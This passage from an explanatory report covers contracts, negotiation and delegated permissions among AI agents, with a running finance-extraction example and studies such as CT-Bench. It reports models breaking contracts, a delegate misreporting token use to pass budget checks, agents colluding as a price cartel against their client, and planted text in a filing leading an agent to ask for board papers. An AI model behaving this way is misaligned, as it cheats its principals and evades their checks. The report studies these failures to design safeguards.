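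Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, changes what counts as keeping the contract. He divides the terms into hard constraints, where one violation is a breach, and soft constraints, which the agent may violate briefly if it recovers. Reading only one folder would be a hard constraint. Giving a page number with every figure could be soft, because a checker can return an incomplete row and the agent can correct it. An agent satisfies the contract if two things are each true with probability at least $p$:

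- The agent keeps every hard constraint at every step.
- Whenever the share of soft constraints it keeps falls below $1-\delta$, the share returns to that level within $k$ steps.

Bhardwaj uses a short calculation to show why recovery matters. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability $q$, and a recovery procedure repairs a violation with probability $r$. Over $T$ steps,

$$P(\text{no violation}) = q^T, \qquad P(\text{no unrepaired violation}) \ge 1 - T(1-q)(1-r)$$

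If each filing is one step and $q$ is 0.99, the outside agent has a 67% chance of completing all 40 without a violation. If the checker and the agent together repair 95% of violations, the chance that no violation remains at the end is at least 98%. The calculation assumes that violations are independent, which may be wrong for the filings, because an agent that misreads one unusual table layout will probably misread every filing that uses it.

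Bhardwaj tested contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This is weak evidence that contracts improve behaviour, because agents without contracts had no stated terms to check against. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, so "hard" describes how serious a violation is and doesn't guarantee that the software prevents it.

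### Failing closed, failing open and the limits of LDP

A contract must also specify what happens when a check fails. A system that fails closed rejects the result, while one that fails open accepts it and records the problem. In Prakash's example, a delegator allows a delegate 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers use to measure a model's work) to write a summary, but the delegate uses 8,200. Because the contract fails closed, the delegator's software returns a contract violation error with the summary attached as partial output. The delegator can then read the summary, accept it anyway or send the task to a cheaper delegate.

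If the outside agent delivers 39 good rows and one blank, fail-closed terms keep the table out of the accounts until somebody looks at it. Fail-open terms let it in, with a note in a log that perhaps nobody reads. Failing closed makes sense when the next step is hard to undo, and failing open suits a draft that a person will check anyway. LDP has one failure setting for the whole contract, so the finance agent cannot accept a late table but reject an overpriced one unless it splits the job or adds its own rules.

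LDP also sorts errors into categories so that software can respond without interpreting a written message. A network failure calls for a retry, a delegate's lack of ability calls for a different delegate, and a contract violation calls for a decision by someone with more authority.

The format does little to make a delegate comply, and Prakash describes it as a way to express policy rather than enforce it. He acknowledges several limits:

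- **Free-form criteria.** The success criteria are ordinary text, and the software checks only the deadline and the budget. "One row per filing" has no effect until someone writes a program to count the rows.
- **Delegates that ignore the terms.** The contract is optional, and an agent that doesn't understand it processes the task as if it were absent.
- **Misreported use.** A delegate that used 8,200 tokens can report 5,900 and pass the budget check. Prakash suggests billing through the platform or cryptographic receipts as future remedies.
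- **Unenforced depth.** The contract records how many times agents may pass the task on, but nothing stops them from going further.

Another weakness is that the delegator checks the result only when it arrives, which is too late to recover money the delegate has spent or a document it has leaked. The finance agent should therefore put the 20-dollar limit in the payment service and the folder limit in the credential. The LDP contract is still useful as a shared record of what the parties agreed.

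### Why contracts have gaps

A contract can be wrong even if it is perfectly enforced. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that economists and legal scholars have long recognised that it is routinely impossible to write complete contracts, which would have a term for every action and circumstance.

Contracts have gaps partly because people cannot foresee everything that may matter. Covering even the foreseeable cases may cost more than the job is worth, especially when the job pays only 20 dollars. Some terms, such as a promise that the outside agent's operator won't use what it learns, are useless because no one could verify a breach. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or because raising a point would reveal a secret. For example, if the company wants the revenue figures to choose a firm to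 buy, the finance agent has good reason not to say so. But without knowing the purpose, the outside agent may not realize that the figures must be comparable.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid to carry boxes across a room. A vase later appears in the way. The contract has no term about vases, but the worker walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean losing money, work or other people's respect. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

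An AI agent's contract may lack both legal and social enforcement. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the law does not generally recognise an agent as a person liable for a breach. A court may hold its operator liable, but hardly anyone would sue over a 20-dollar job. Social penalties also work poorly because, as Ye and Tan note, a system typically creates an agent for one task and then discards it, so there is no lasting agent to punish.

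Norms are less clear-cut. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 about machines that pursue a programmed reward. Today's language models have learned much about human conventions from text, and many would avoid the vase. The company still can't be sure that a particular model will infer the right convention every time, or that the model's operator wants it to. The program that counts rows and validates numbers applies only the rules that someone wrote.

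Suppose 31 of the filings report revenue in dollars, six in euros and three in yen. The outside agent copies each figure correctly. The table has 40 rows, every entry is a valid number, and every figure that the clerk samples matches its filing. The work is also on time and within budget, so the software accepts it and pays. The finance agent then ranks the firms by revenue. A Japanese firm with 90 billion yen ranks far above an American firm with 2 billion dollars, although at 150 yen to the dollar its revenue is only 600 million dollars. Checking all 40 figures against the filings would not have caught the error, because each figure was copied correctly.

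A currency column would let somebody convert the figures and correct the ranking, but the contract would then need to specify an exchange rate and its date. The firms may also have different financial years, and some may have restated their revenue in a footnote.

Adding terms can even make the work worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from economics that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is hard to measure. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to teach to the test. If the finance agent offered a bonus for delivery before 17:00, the outside agent would have less reason to look for restatements in the footnotes.

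### Looking for gaps before the work starts

One remedy is to search for a useless result that satisfies every term. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. They propose "formalizer" agents that draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for such counterexamples before anyone signs. A formalizer working on the filings might produce a table with one revenue figure in yen and ask whether the company would accept it. Ciliberto and colleagues present this as a possible approach and have not tested it.

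The search can fail if the model that looks for gaps has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the contract. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together when one hands work to the other. In its main test of 18,000 tasks, two copies of the same model both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened this link, and also choosing a different vendor made no significant further difference. The experiment measured failures to comply with contracts, not failures to spot gaps in them, but it gives the finance agent a reason to use a different model for the search.

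The company can also examine the data before it settles the terms. Song recommends checking real records for units, blanks, coverage and conflicting sources, because column names and written descriptions can hide differences. Nine filings are in foreign currencies, so a random sample of ten has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The clerk still has to look at the currency, so it helps to provide Song's list of questions.

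Design by contract also suggests checking the postconditions of one step against the preconditions of the next. Ranking firms requires figures in the same currency for comparable periods. The extraction contract guarantees neither, and the check reveals this gap before the outside agent opens any filings. This works only if someone has written down the next step's preconditions.

Reviewed templates let many jobs reuse the same careful drafting. A standard contract for financial extraction could include fields for the currency, unit, reporting period and page number. Working these out from scratch would hardly be worthwhile for one 20-dollar job. But a mistake in the template affects every contract that uses it. A template can also fit the type of work but not its purpose. Terms that are good enough for archiving filings may not be good enough for comparing takeover targets.

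The contract can require the outside agent to ask about gaps that nobody finds in advance. Song distinguishes three responses that a contract should specify: clarifying when the request is ambiguous, abstaining when the agent lacks the evidence to answer, and escalating when a responsible person should decide. If the filings use several currencies, the agent should ask whether to convert the figures. If a scan is unreadable, it should report that it has no figure. If a filing contains what looks like unpublished information, it should refer the matter to someone at the company.

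A duty to ask helps only if the agent notices the problem. An agent that assumes every figure is in dollars won't ask about the currency. Too many questions also defeat the purpose of delegating, so Song tracks how often an agent stops when it has the evidence and authority to continue.

An attack can also come through a question. In the earlier example, planted text in filing 23 led the outside agent to ask for the company's board papers, and the finance agent opened the folder. The contract should let the finance agent answer questions about what the terms mean but require a person's approval for any new access. It also needs a rule for questions that arrive at 17:50, such as letting the outside agent deliver the rows it has finished, mark the others as unresolved and receive 50 cents for each accepted figure.

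## Letting agents negotiate their own contracts

So far the company has written all the terms, and the outside agent could only accept or decline them. The agent may want different terms, such as half the money in advance or an extra hour for scanned filings. The A2A protocol lets the two agents discuss these changes over several messages. But as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out, the protocol doesn't address strategy, so nothing in it stops an agent from accepting a bad offer. An agreement is also worth little if either agent can ignore it once the other has done its part.

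### How a transfer makes cooperation pay

Suppose the outside agent can either check its figures or guess the difficult ones, and the finance agent can either pay in full or dispute the invoice without good reason. The table gives each side's gain in dollars, with the finance agent's first.

| | Outside agent checks | Outside agent guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Finance agent pays | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Finance agent disputes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

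Each agent gains a dollar more by letting the other down, whatever the other does. Both therefore do so and gain 1 dollar each, when each would have gained 2 if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that lets the other down must pay the other $1.50. If each lets the other down, the payments cancel.

| | Outside agent checks | Outside agent guesses |
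|---|---|---|
| Finance agent pays | 2, 2 | 1.50, 1.50 |
| Finance agent disputes | 1.50, 1.50 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now each agent's best choice, whatever the other does. Both have a selfish reason to sign, because each expects 2 dollars with the contract and 1 without it. Any transfer above 1 dollar would have the same effect.

The transfer works only if someone can detect the breach and collect the money. If the clerk catches only half the guesses, the outside agent expects to pay 75 cents per guess, and guessing becomes profitable again. The transfer would then have to exceed 2 dollars to deter it.

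### Formal contracts in reinforcement learning

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same game with every payoff 3 lower, and extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the transfers happen automatically. An agent can still act as it likes, but it cannot avoid the transfers its actions trigger.

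They prove that, under certain conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could do better at any point in the game by changing only its own strategy. The result requires that:

- every agent sees the full state of the game;
- contracts can attach a transfer to any action in any situation, and the transfer can be as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game;
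- only one agent makes proposals.

The proposer can then penalise every departure from the best joint plan so heavily that no departure pays. It can also charge the others a fee for signing. If $W^*$ is the highest possible total and $V_j$ is what agent $j$ would get without a contract, the proposer ends up with

$$W^* - \sum_{j \neq \text{proposer}} V_j$$

In the example, the total is 4 dollars and the other agent would get 1 without a contract, so the proposer can keep 3. The contract produces the best total, but the proposer takes the whole improvement. The result can also fail when two agents can propose contracts, because one may act badly at first to get a better deal when it is the other's turn to propose.

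Christoffersen and colleagues tested the idea with groups of two, four and eight agents. In one game, agents earned reward by eating apples, which grew only if someone cleaned a river, and cleaning earned nothing. A contract let one agent pay others for each piece of waste they removed. In the more complex games, agents that were first exposed to many random contracts during training nearly always earned at least as much total reward as agents trained jointly to maximise it. The exception was a two-agent game with enough apples for both, where there was hardly any conflict to resolve. The researchers designed each type of contract by hand and left the agents to choose one number, such as the price per piece of waste, so the experiments didn't test whether agents can draft terms.

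### Language models with and without enforcement

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. All six consistently defected when nothing supported cooperation. It then tested repeated play, records of past behaviour, a mediator that could choose on the agents' behalf, and contracts with payments. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation that relied on repeated play fell sharply when partners changed, which matters for a finance agent that may never hire the same extractor twice.

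A contract that exists only in words has much less effect. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, simulated a customer and a caterer carrying out a contract over 11 weeks with nothing to enforce it. They tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, against a program that kept to the contract for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically broke the contract by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived.

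Breaches remained just as common when the terms were easier to meet, so difficulty doesn't explain them. The prompt matters more, because the researchers used it to instruct the models to maximise their own gain. When they also told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the models usually earned less. An operator that profits from breaches therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and the finance agent can't see the outside agent's prompt.

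### CT-Bench

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate terms that a program or another model then enforced. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a board of 16 squares. Both players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral corners. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but gets nothing if it doesn't reach it.

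The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20, each player can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs help. In the main version of the game, players promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later moves, because they cannot swap chips on the spot. They can break these promises, and a player that gets help first may have no reason to help in return.

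Before the first move, the players had up to eight turns to agree on a contract, which took one of three forms:

- **Squares, in code.** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A judging model turns the agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and a program transfers the chips. A player that can't supply a promised chip scores zero.
- **Squares, in ordinary language.** The players negotiate the same thing, but their conversation itself serves as the contract. The judging model rereads it at each move to decide whether the contract covers that move.
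- **Points, in code.** Each player promises up to 20 of its points to the other if it reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two sizes of Qwen 3. They told every model to care only about its own score and had it play against a copy of itself. The last column of the table gives the share of the 40 unequal boards on which both players did better than they could have without dealing with each other.

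| Contract | Share of highest possible total score | Both players finished | Both gained on unequal boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Squares, in code | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |
| Points, in code | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |

The contract for squares written in code did best because it guaranteed a player the chips it needed when it needed them. A promise of points gives the other player a reason to help, but that player can still break its promise to do so.

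Players did worse with the ordinary-language contract than with no contract, particularly on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished on only 46% of those boards, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the coded one. Both contracts covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to arrange the rest during play. They agreed on 1.4 further deals per game with the coded contract but only 0.7 with the ordinary-language one. Models that declined to trade cited the contract as their reason in 94% of cases with the ordinary-language contract and 74% with the coded one. They apparently relied on an agreement that didn't cover their whole route.

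The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because only the coded version required both players to confirm a written summary, and that step alone might have exposed some gaps. The judging model doesn't seem to have been the problem, since it wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, but the check that found those errors would not have found moves the model wrongly refused.

The average gain came mostly from three models. With the coded contract for squares, the share of boards that both players finished rose from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 80% for the larger Qwen, and from 26% to 68% for the smaller Qwen. The share rose only from 82% to 86% for Haiku and fell slightly for both Llama models. When players could swap chips immediately, the average share rose only from 65% to 71%, as one would expect if contracts mainly protect against broken promises.

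In a separate test on boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 played against different models. The smaller Qwen kept only 6 of 102 promises when it moved first. Against it, GPT-4.1 averaged at most 3.2 points without a contract and about 51 with the coded one. Haiku kept every promise, and adding the contract lowered the pair's combined score from about 132 to 120 out of 140. Binding terms are most useful with an unreliable partner and can worsen results with a reliable one.

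Results were poor when the players' positions were unequal. Without a contract, no model found a deal that benefited both players on any of the 40 boards. The coded contract for squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's, so the stronger player had little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to work out which new routes a contract would open and fell back on even splits.

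These are small experiments with models from 2025, and every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract type. The prompts also gave the players each other's best routes, which an outside agent and a finance agent would have to discover for themselves.

### Marro's ARIA project

Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa studied whether agents can design, negotiate and follow their own rules for interacting. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the study as one of several short exploratory projects. In an ARIA interview, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that two agents that don't trust each other can negotiate a useful contract and write it as a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out the terms automatically. He says agents can do in seconds what may take people months.

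*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a simple case in which the hiring agent deposits the payment and a program releases it on proof that the work is done. In CT-Bench, the researchers supplied the contract format and the program that enforced the contracts, whereas Marro's agents wrote the enforcing program themselves.

Marro's claim that no one can undermine this kind of enforcement is too strong. A blockchain makes it very hard to stop or alter the program, but the program may contain a mistake. The program also can't check whether a revenue figure matches a filing unless someone supplies that information. The interview supports the claim that agents can negotiate their own contracts, but it gives no success rates. Marro's next goal is to have hundreds of agents design whole systems of collaboration, which the project didn't test.

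### One-sided terms

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between buyers and sellers. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the available value. But the weaker side in a negotiation may accept almost anything that is better than no deal. In one CT-Bench game between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player demanded 20 points for its help and the weaker one offered 5. They settled on 18, with nothing in return. A better model can have the same effect as a better position. In Anthropic's Project Deal, also described in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings, and the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones.

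An agent can protect itself by revealing less. On unequal boards, the stronger GPT-4.1 player negotiated a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's position, chips and best route, but only 5.1 when neither could. So the finance agent should not reveal that its limit is 20 dollars or that it has found no other extractor. Getting a second quote would help more, because it would then have a real alternative.

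Market designers can limit how much a contract may transfer between agents. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest this for fairness, but they acknowledge that the limit may rule out the contract with the highest total payoff.

Knowing the other side's record doesn't solve the problem either. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five agents played repeated negotiation games, and one of them was secretly hostile. The others identified it within a few games, but their results didn't improve significantly until they received guidance on using that knowledge.

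### Clauses with two readings

Suppose the agents agree on "revenue for 2025". The finance agent means the calendar year, but the outside agent uses each firm's financial year. The wording allows either reading. A judging model could choose one, but only after the outside agent has done the work.

The coded contracts in CT-Bench suggest an earlier remedy, turning the conversation into specific fields that both sides confirm. If both then sign one formal contract and leave enforcement to a third party, as Ciliberto and colleagues propose, the enforcing software has only one reading to apply. Both agents can still misunderstand a field, but they could reduce that risk by first working through an example, such as a firm whose financial year ends in March.

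A Ricardian contract combines legal prose with code. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract* reports the two companies' claim that incorporated AI agents negotiated, signed and carried out such a contract. The prose gives a court something to read, but it may conflict with the code, so the contract should state which one prevails. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the UK Law Commission concluded in 2021 that the law of England and Wales can support smart legal contracts, but identified open questions about their formation, interpretation and remedies.

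### Deals that harm outsiders

The transfer in the first example can also support a cartel. Suppose two extraction agents both charge 20 dollars, and each could win more work by charging 15. They sign a contract under which whichever agent cuts its price pays the other. Neither now has a reason to compete, and the finance agent, their client, pays more. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows that contracts maximise the total payoff for the agents in the game, and the client isn't one of them.

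*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that agents can coordinate such schemes in ordinary language, which makes them harder to detect than schemes that need a special protocol.

One reply is to give everyone affected a say. *Smart Contracting in Network Markets* (Duffie and Wang, 2026) analyses a protocol in which contracts between firms in a network become binding only if every firm approves the terms proposed to it. In the model, the firms immediately agree on socially efficient terms. The protocol could suit a purchase that depends on both a lender and a seller agreeing. It wouldn't stop the cartel, which has no reason to invite its clients into the network.

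A service that enforces contracts could refuse those that fix prices for third parties, though the agents might then take their contract to a public blockchain. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which Marro and La Malfa also worked on, instead calls for prosocial agents, which would weigh other people's interests even when the rules don't require it. A client can't rely on the agents being prosocial either, because the cartel's operators choose which agents to run.

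### Deals the principal would refuse

The outside agent might offer a $2 discount if it can keep the filings to train its own models. The finance agent, whose task is to get the figures cheaply, might accept, although nobody at the company would.

Models sometimes accept bad deals, even by the measure they are trying to maximise. In the study by Sajja and colleagues, 15.1% of the catering contracts that models negotiated failed to leave both sides better off than having no deal. In one environment with highly uncertain prices and losses, only three of nine model pairings reached mutually beneficial terms on average. The models also left out clauses for events such as a missed delivery unless the prompt suggested them, and adding those clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

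*Loyal Agents* (2026) proposes training agents to protect their principals' interests when the other side has information they lack. The company can also take the most important decisions away from the model. Before the finance agent signs, ordinary software can compare the terms with the company's record of what the agent may agree to, and send any term not in the record to a person. A right to keep the filings would not be in that record, so it would go to a person no matter how good the discount was.

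Software can set the price as well. In the study by Sajja and colleagues, pairs of simple programs that made gradual concessions did better than the language models. Applied to the extraction job, such a program might aim for 12 dollars at first and raise the highest price it will accept to 20 by the end of the negotiation:

$$p(t) = 12 + 8\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the time that has passed, $T$ is the time allowed, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the program concedes. Halfway through, the program accepts up to 16 dollars if $\beta$ is 1 and up to 14 if $\beta$ is 0.5. The language model can still explain the offers and discuss the other terms, but no argument from the outside agent can raise the price above 20. The study didn't test these programs against language models. An opponent that recognised the rule could wait for the last offer.

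The company should set these limits before it makes the contract hard to break. If the finance agent signs away the right to the filings in an ordinary message, someone at the company may still be able to object. But if it signs a program that delivers the files automatically, the outside agent may have them before anyone reads the terms.

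## Passing work, budgets and authority down a chain of agents

Once the finance agent and the outside agent have agreed on terms, the outside agent may delegate again. Suppose it splits the 40 filings evenly among four sub-agents. The sub-agent with filings 1 to 10 cannot read a scanned table in filing 7, so it hires a specialist agent to read it. The company chose only the outside agent, but the specialist now reads the company's file and spends part of the company's 20 dollars.

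Any number of agents can read the same file, so to limit access it is enough to compare each agent's access with that of the agent above it. Limiting budgets also requires adding up what all the sub-agents receive, because two agents cannot spend the same dollar.

### Narrowing a token at each hop

The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built issues a new, narrower token for every hand-over. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed the macaroon, a type of token for cloud services. An agent that holds a macaroon can narrow it without contacting anyone.

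A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions in plain text and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the same key and message gets the same code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. The first signature uses a secret key $K$ that only the file server has. Each later signature uses the previous one as its key:

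$$
\begin{aligned}
s_0 &= \text{HMAC}(K,\ \text{“job 001”})\\
s_1 &= \text{HMAC}(s_0,\ \text{“files 1–40, read only, until 18:00”})\\
s_2 &= \text{HMAC}(s_1,\ \text{“files 1–10”})\\
s_3 &= \text{HMAC}(s_2,\ \text{“file 7”})
\end{aligned}
$$

The token carries only the latest signature. In the running case, it passes through three hops:

1. The finance agent starts with $s_0$, which opens the whole file store. It adds the first restriction and gives the outside agent the token with $s_1$, which allows reading all 40 filings.
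2. The outside agent adds "files 1–10" and passes the token with $s_2$ to the sub-agent.
3. The sub-agent adds "file 7" and passes the token with $s_3$ to the specialist, which tries to write a corrected figure into the filing. The file server recomputes the signatures from $K$ and finds that the last one matches. It then tests every restriction against the request. The file and the time are acceptable, but the request is not a read, so the server refuses it.

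The specialist could delete the words "read only" from its token, but the signature would no longer match. It would need $s_0$ to compute a valid one, and $s_0$ never left the finance agent. Adding "writing allowed" would not help, because the server requires every restriction to hold.

Narrowing protects the company only from agents further down the chain. An attacker who takes over the finance agent gets $s_0$ and the whole file store, so the company should give the finance agent a token that works only for this job.

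Only the file server can verify a macaroon, because only the server has $K$. The specialist can't tell whether its token is genuine without trying to use it. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only advantages of macaroons over older public-key systems are speed and ease of adoption.

### Token exchange and tokens tied to a holder

The main alternative is token exchange in OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf at another service. An agent sends its token to a central identity service and asks for a narrower one. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) compares this with its own system, which uses macaroons. It reports that with macaroons, delegation operations were 30 times faster, and delegation added half as much delay and used as little as a third of the bandwidth.

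These savings matter in a system where thousands of agents constantly divide up work. But the filings need at most five hand-overs below the outside agent's level, and a few extra requests would hardly affect a job that lasts an afternoon. Token exchange also lets the identity service monitor each hand-over and refuse it. Veski and colleagues assume that the code running each agent is trustworthy and that only the language model's reasoning is unreliable, which suits a company's own agents better than a stranger's.

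Unlike these two methods, CAPMAS determines which restrictions a task needs. Before any agent starts, it compares the wording of a request with descriptions of the available permissions. In a system with more than 3,100 functions, it found the right set of permissions for about 90% of test requests. For the rest, a sub-agent might lack a permission it needs, and no agent in the chain could add it.

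A macaroon is also a bearer credential, so anyone who copies the specialist's token from a log can read filing 7 until 18:00. To prevent this, a token can name a public key and work only for a program that proves it holds the matching private key. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, points to mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates, as an existing way to tie OAuth tokens to a sender, but notes that these certificates identify a machine, not a particular program running on it. Madden (2024) says a macaroon can carry, as a restriction, the OAuth field that names the holder's key, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

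Tying a token to its holder conflicts with letting agents narrow it themselves. Nobody can remove a restriction from a macaroon, so one tied to the outside agent's key is useless to its sub-agents. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) avoids this by having each delegator sign a separate statement that names its delegate. A checker follows these statements back to a token from the company's policy software. At each hop, the number of permitted calls can't increase and the expiry time can't move later. The action and the resource stay the same, so this rule alone can't narrow access from 40 filings to ten.

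AgentCap also limits how many times a token can be handed down a chain of agents. The number of remaining hand-overs must fall at each hop, so a token that starts with two cannot be handed over three times. This limits the length of the chain but not how many agents each agent can hire. If each could hire 100 others, two hops would allow 10,000 agents at the bottom. The limit also doesn't stop a sub-agent from passing on what it has read.

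Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their system in controlled scenarios with one or several agents. It blocked every unauthorised action and allowed every legitimate one they tried. They chose the scenarios themselves, and the system's guarantee holds only if the policy is correct.

### A budget that several agents share

AgentCap compares each delegate's call budget with its delegator's. If the company applied the same rule to money, each of the four sub-agents could ask for 6 dollars and pass, because 6 is less than the delegator's 20, but together they could spend 24 dollars.

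Ye and Tan add up the delegated budgets. Their Agent Contracts framework, published in January 2026, defines a contract as $C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$. The table shows the contract's seven parts for a sub-agent with ten filings.

| Part | What it specifies | For the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| $I$, inputs | What the agent receives | Filings 1 to 10 |
| $O$, outputs | The format and minimum quality of the result | Ten rows with revenue, currency and page number |
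| $S$, skills | The tools and abilities it may use | Reading files and tables, but not making payments |
| $R$, resources | How much it may consume | 4.50 dollars and 100,000 tokens |
| $T$, time | When it starts and how long it has | Three hours from 14:00 |
| $\Phi$, success criteria | Conditions with weights, and a pass mark | Complete rows 0.8, page numbers 0.2, pass mark 0.8 |
| $\Psi$, termination | Events that end the contract regardless of success | Budget used up, time over, cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

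With these weights, a table without page numbers would pass. A drafter can use the weights to separate essential requirements from those that are only useful, but if the pass mark is too low, an agent could skip something essential and still pass.

A contract starts as *drafted* and becomes *active* when the system reserves its resources. It then ends in one of four states:

- *Fulfilled*, if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits.
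- *Violated*, if it uses up a resource first.
- *Expired*, if time runs out.
- *Terminated*, if someone cancels it.

The framework's resource rule allows spending up to and including the budget, but its definitions also treat the contract as violated as soon as spending reaches the budget. An agent that spends exactly its budget of 4.50 dollars is therefore both within its limit and in breach. A company using the framework should decide which rule applies.

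For several agents, the central rule is that total consumption cannot exceed the parent's budget:

$$\sum_j c_j \le B$$

Here $c_j$ is what agent $j$ consumes and $B$ is the budget they share. To enforce this, the system checks before work starts that the budgets it hands out add up to no more than $B$. The budgets for the filings would total 4 × 6 = 24, which exceeds 20, so the system refuses the allocation. The same check applies if a sub-agent divides its budget further, so adding levels cannot increase the total budget.

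Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% of the budget in reserve for coordination and unexpected costs. If the outside agent holds back 2 dollars of a 20-dollar budget, each of the four sub-agents gets 4.50 dollars. If one sub-agent's documents are mostly scans, the outside agent can give it a larger share. Weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 give it 7.20 dollars and the others 3.60 each. Unspent money goes back into the reserve. If a sub-agent with 4.50 dollars finishes after spending 3, the reserve grows from 2 dollars to 3.50, and the specialist's fee can come from there.

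### Why the limit can still leak

The software gets a model call's token count only after the call ends, so it can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. Suppose four sub-agents have each spent $4.40 of their $4.50, and each then makes a call that costs a dollar. Each has now spent $5.40, for a total of $21.60, even though every allocation followed the rule.

The outside agent can avoid this by capping the length of a model's answer, which limits the cost of a call, and by reserving enough money for one last call per sub-agent. If no call can cost more than a dollar and each agent runs one call at a time, a limit of 4 dollars per sub-agent keeps the total to 20 dollars. The real limit would have to be lower to leave money for the outside agent's own work. A payment to another agent is easier to control because the amount is set before the payment service sends the money.

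### The four experiments

Ye and Tan tested the framework with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two models from 2025.

| Experiment | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | A coder and a reviewer worked on 70 programming problems, once with 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with six rounds and no token limit | 3,461 tokens on average with a contract, 34,606 without |
| Research pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a reporter covered 50 topics, with and without budgets totalling at most 100,000 tokens | No set of allocations exceeded the total |
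| Strategy modes | A model solved 50 logic puzzles in urgent, economical and balanced modes, with 30, 60 and 90 seconds | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| Crisis communication | Agents wrote messages for 24 urgent scenarios, with and without a quality threshold and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens with a contract and no significant difference in quality |

The token limit probably contributed little to the 90% saving in the code experiment. The average contracted run used only 3,461 of its 50,000 tokens, so the limit can rarely have stopped a run. The contracted agents also had fewer rounds and saw how much of their budget remained, and the experiment didn't separate these effects. They solved 37 of the 70 problems, compared with 42 without a contract. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real loss. The contract's clearest benefit was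 more predictable token use, with variance falling by a factor of 525.

The software in the research pipeline refuses excessive allocations, so it would record none in any case. A runaway agent provided a better test of the budget limit. The software halted it after it had used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000, which shows that the limit works but that an agent can overshoot it by 16,000 tokens. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times as high without contracts as with them, but most of that difference came from one disastrous report without a contract. Excluding that report reduces the ratio to 1.4.

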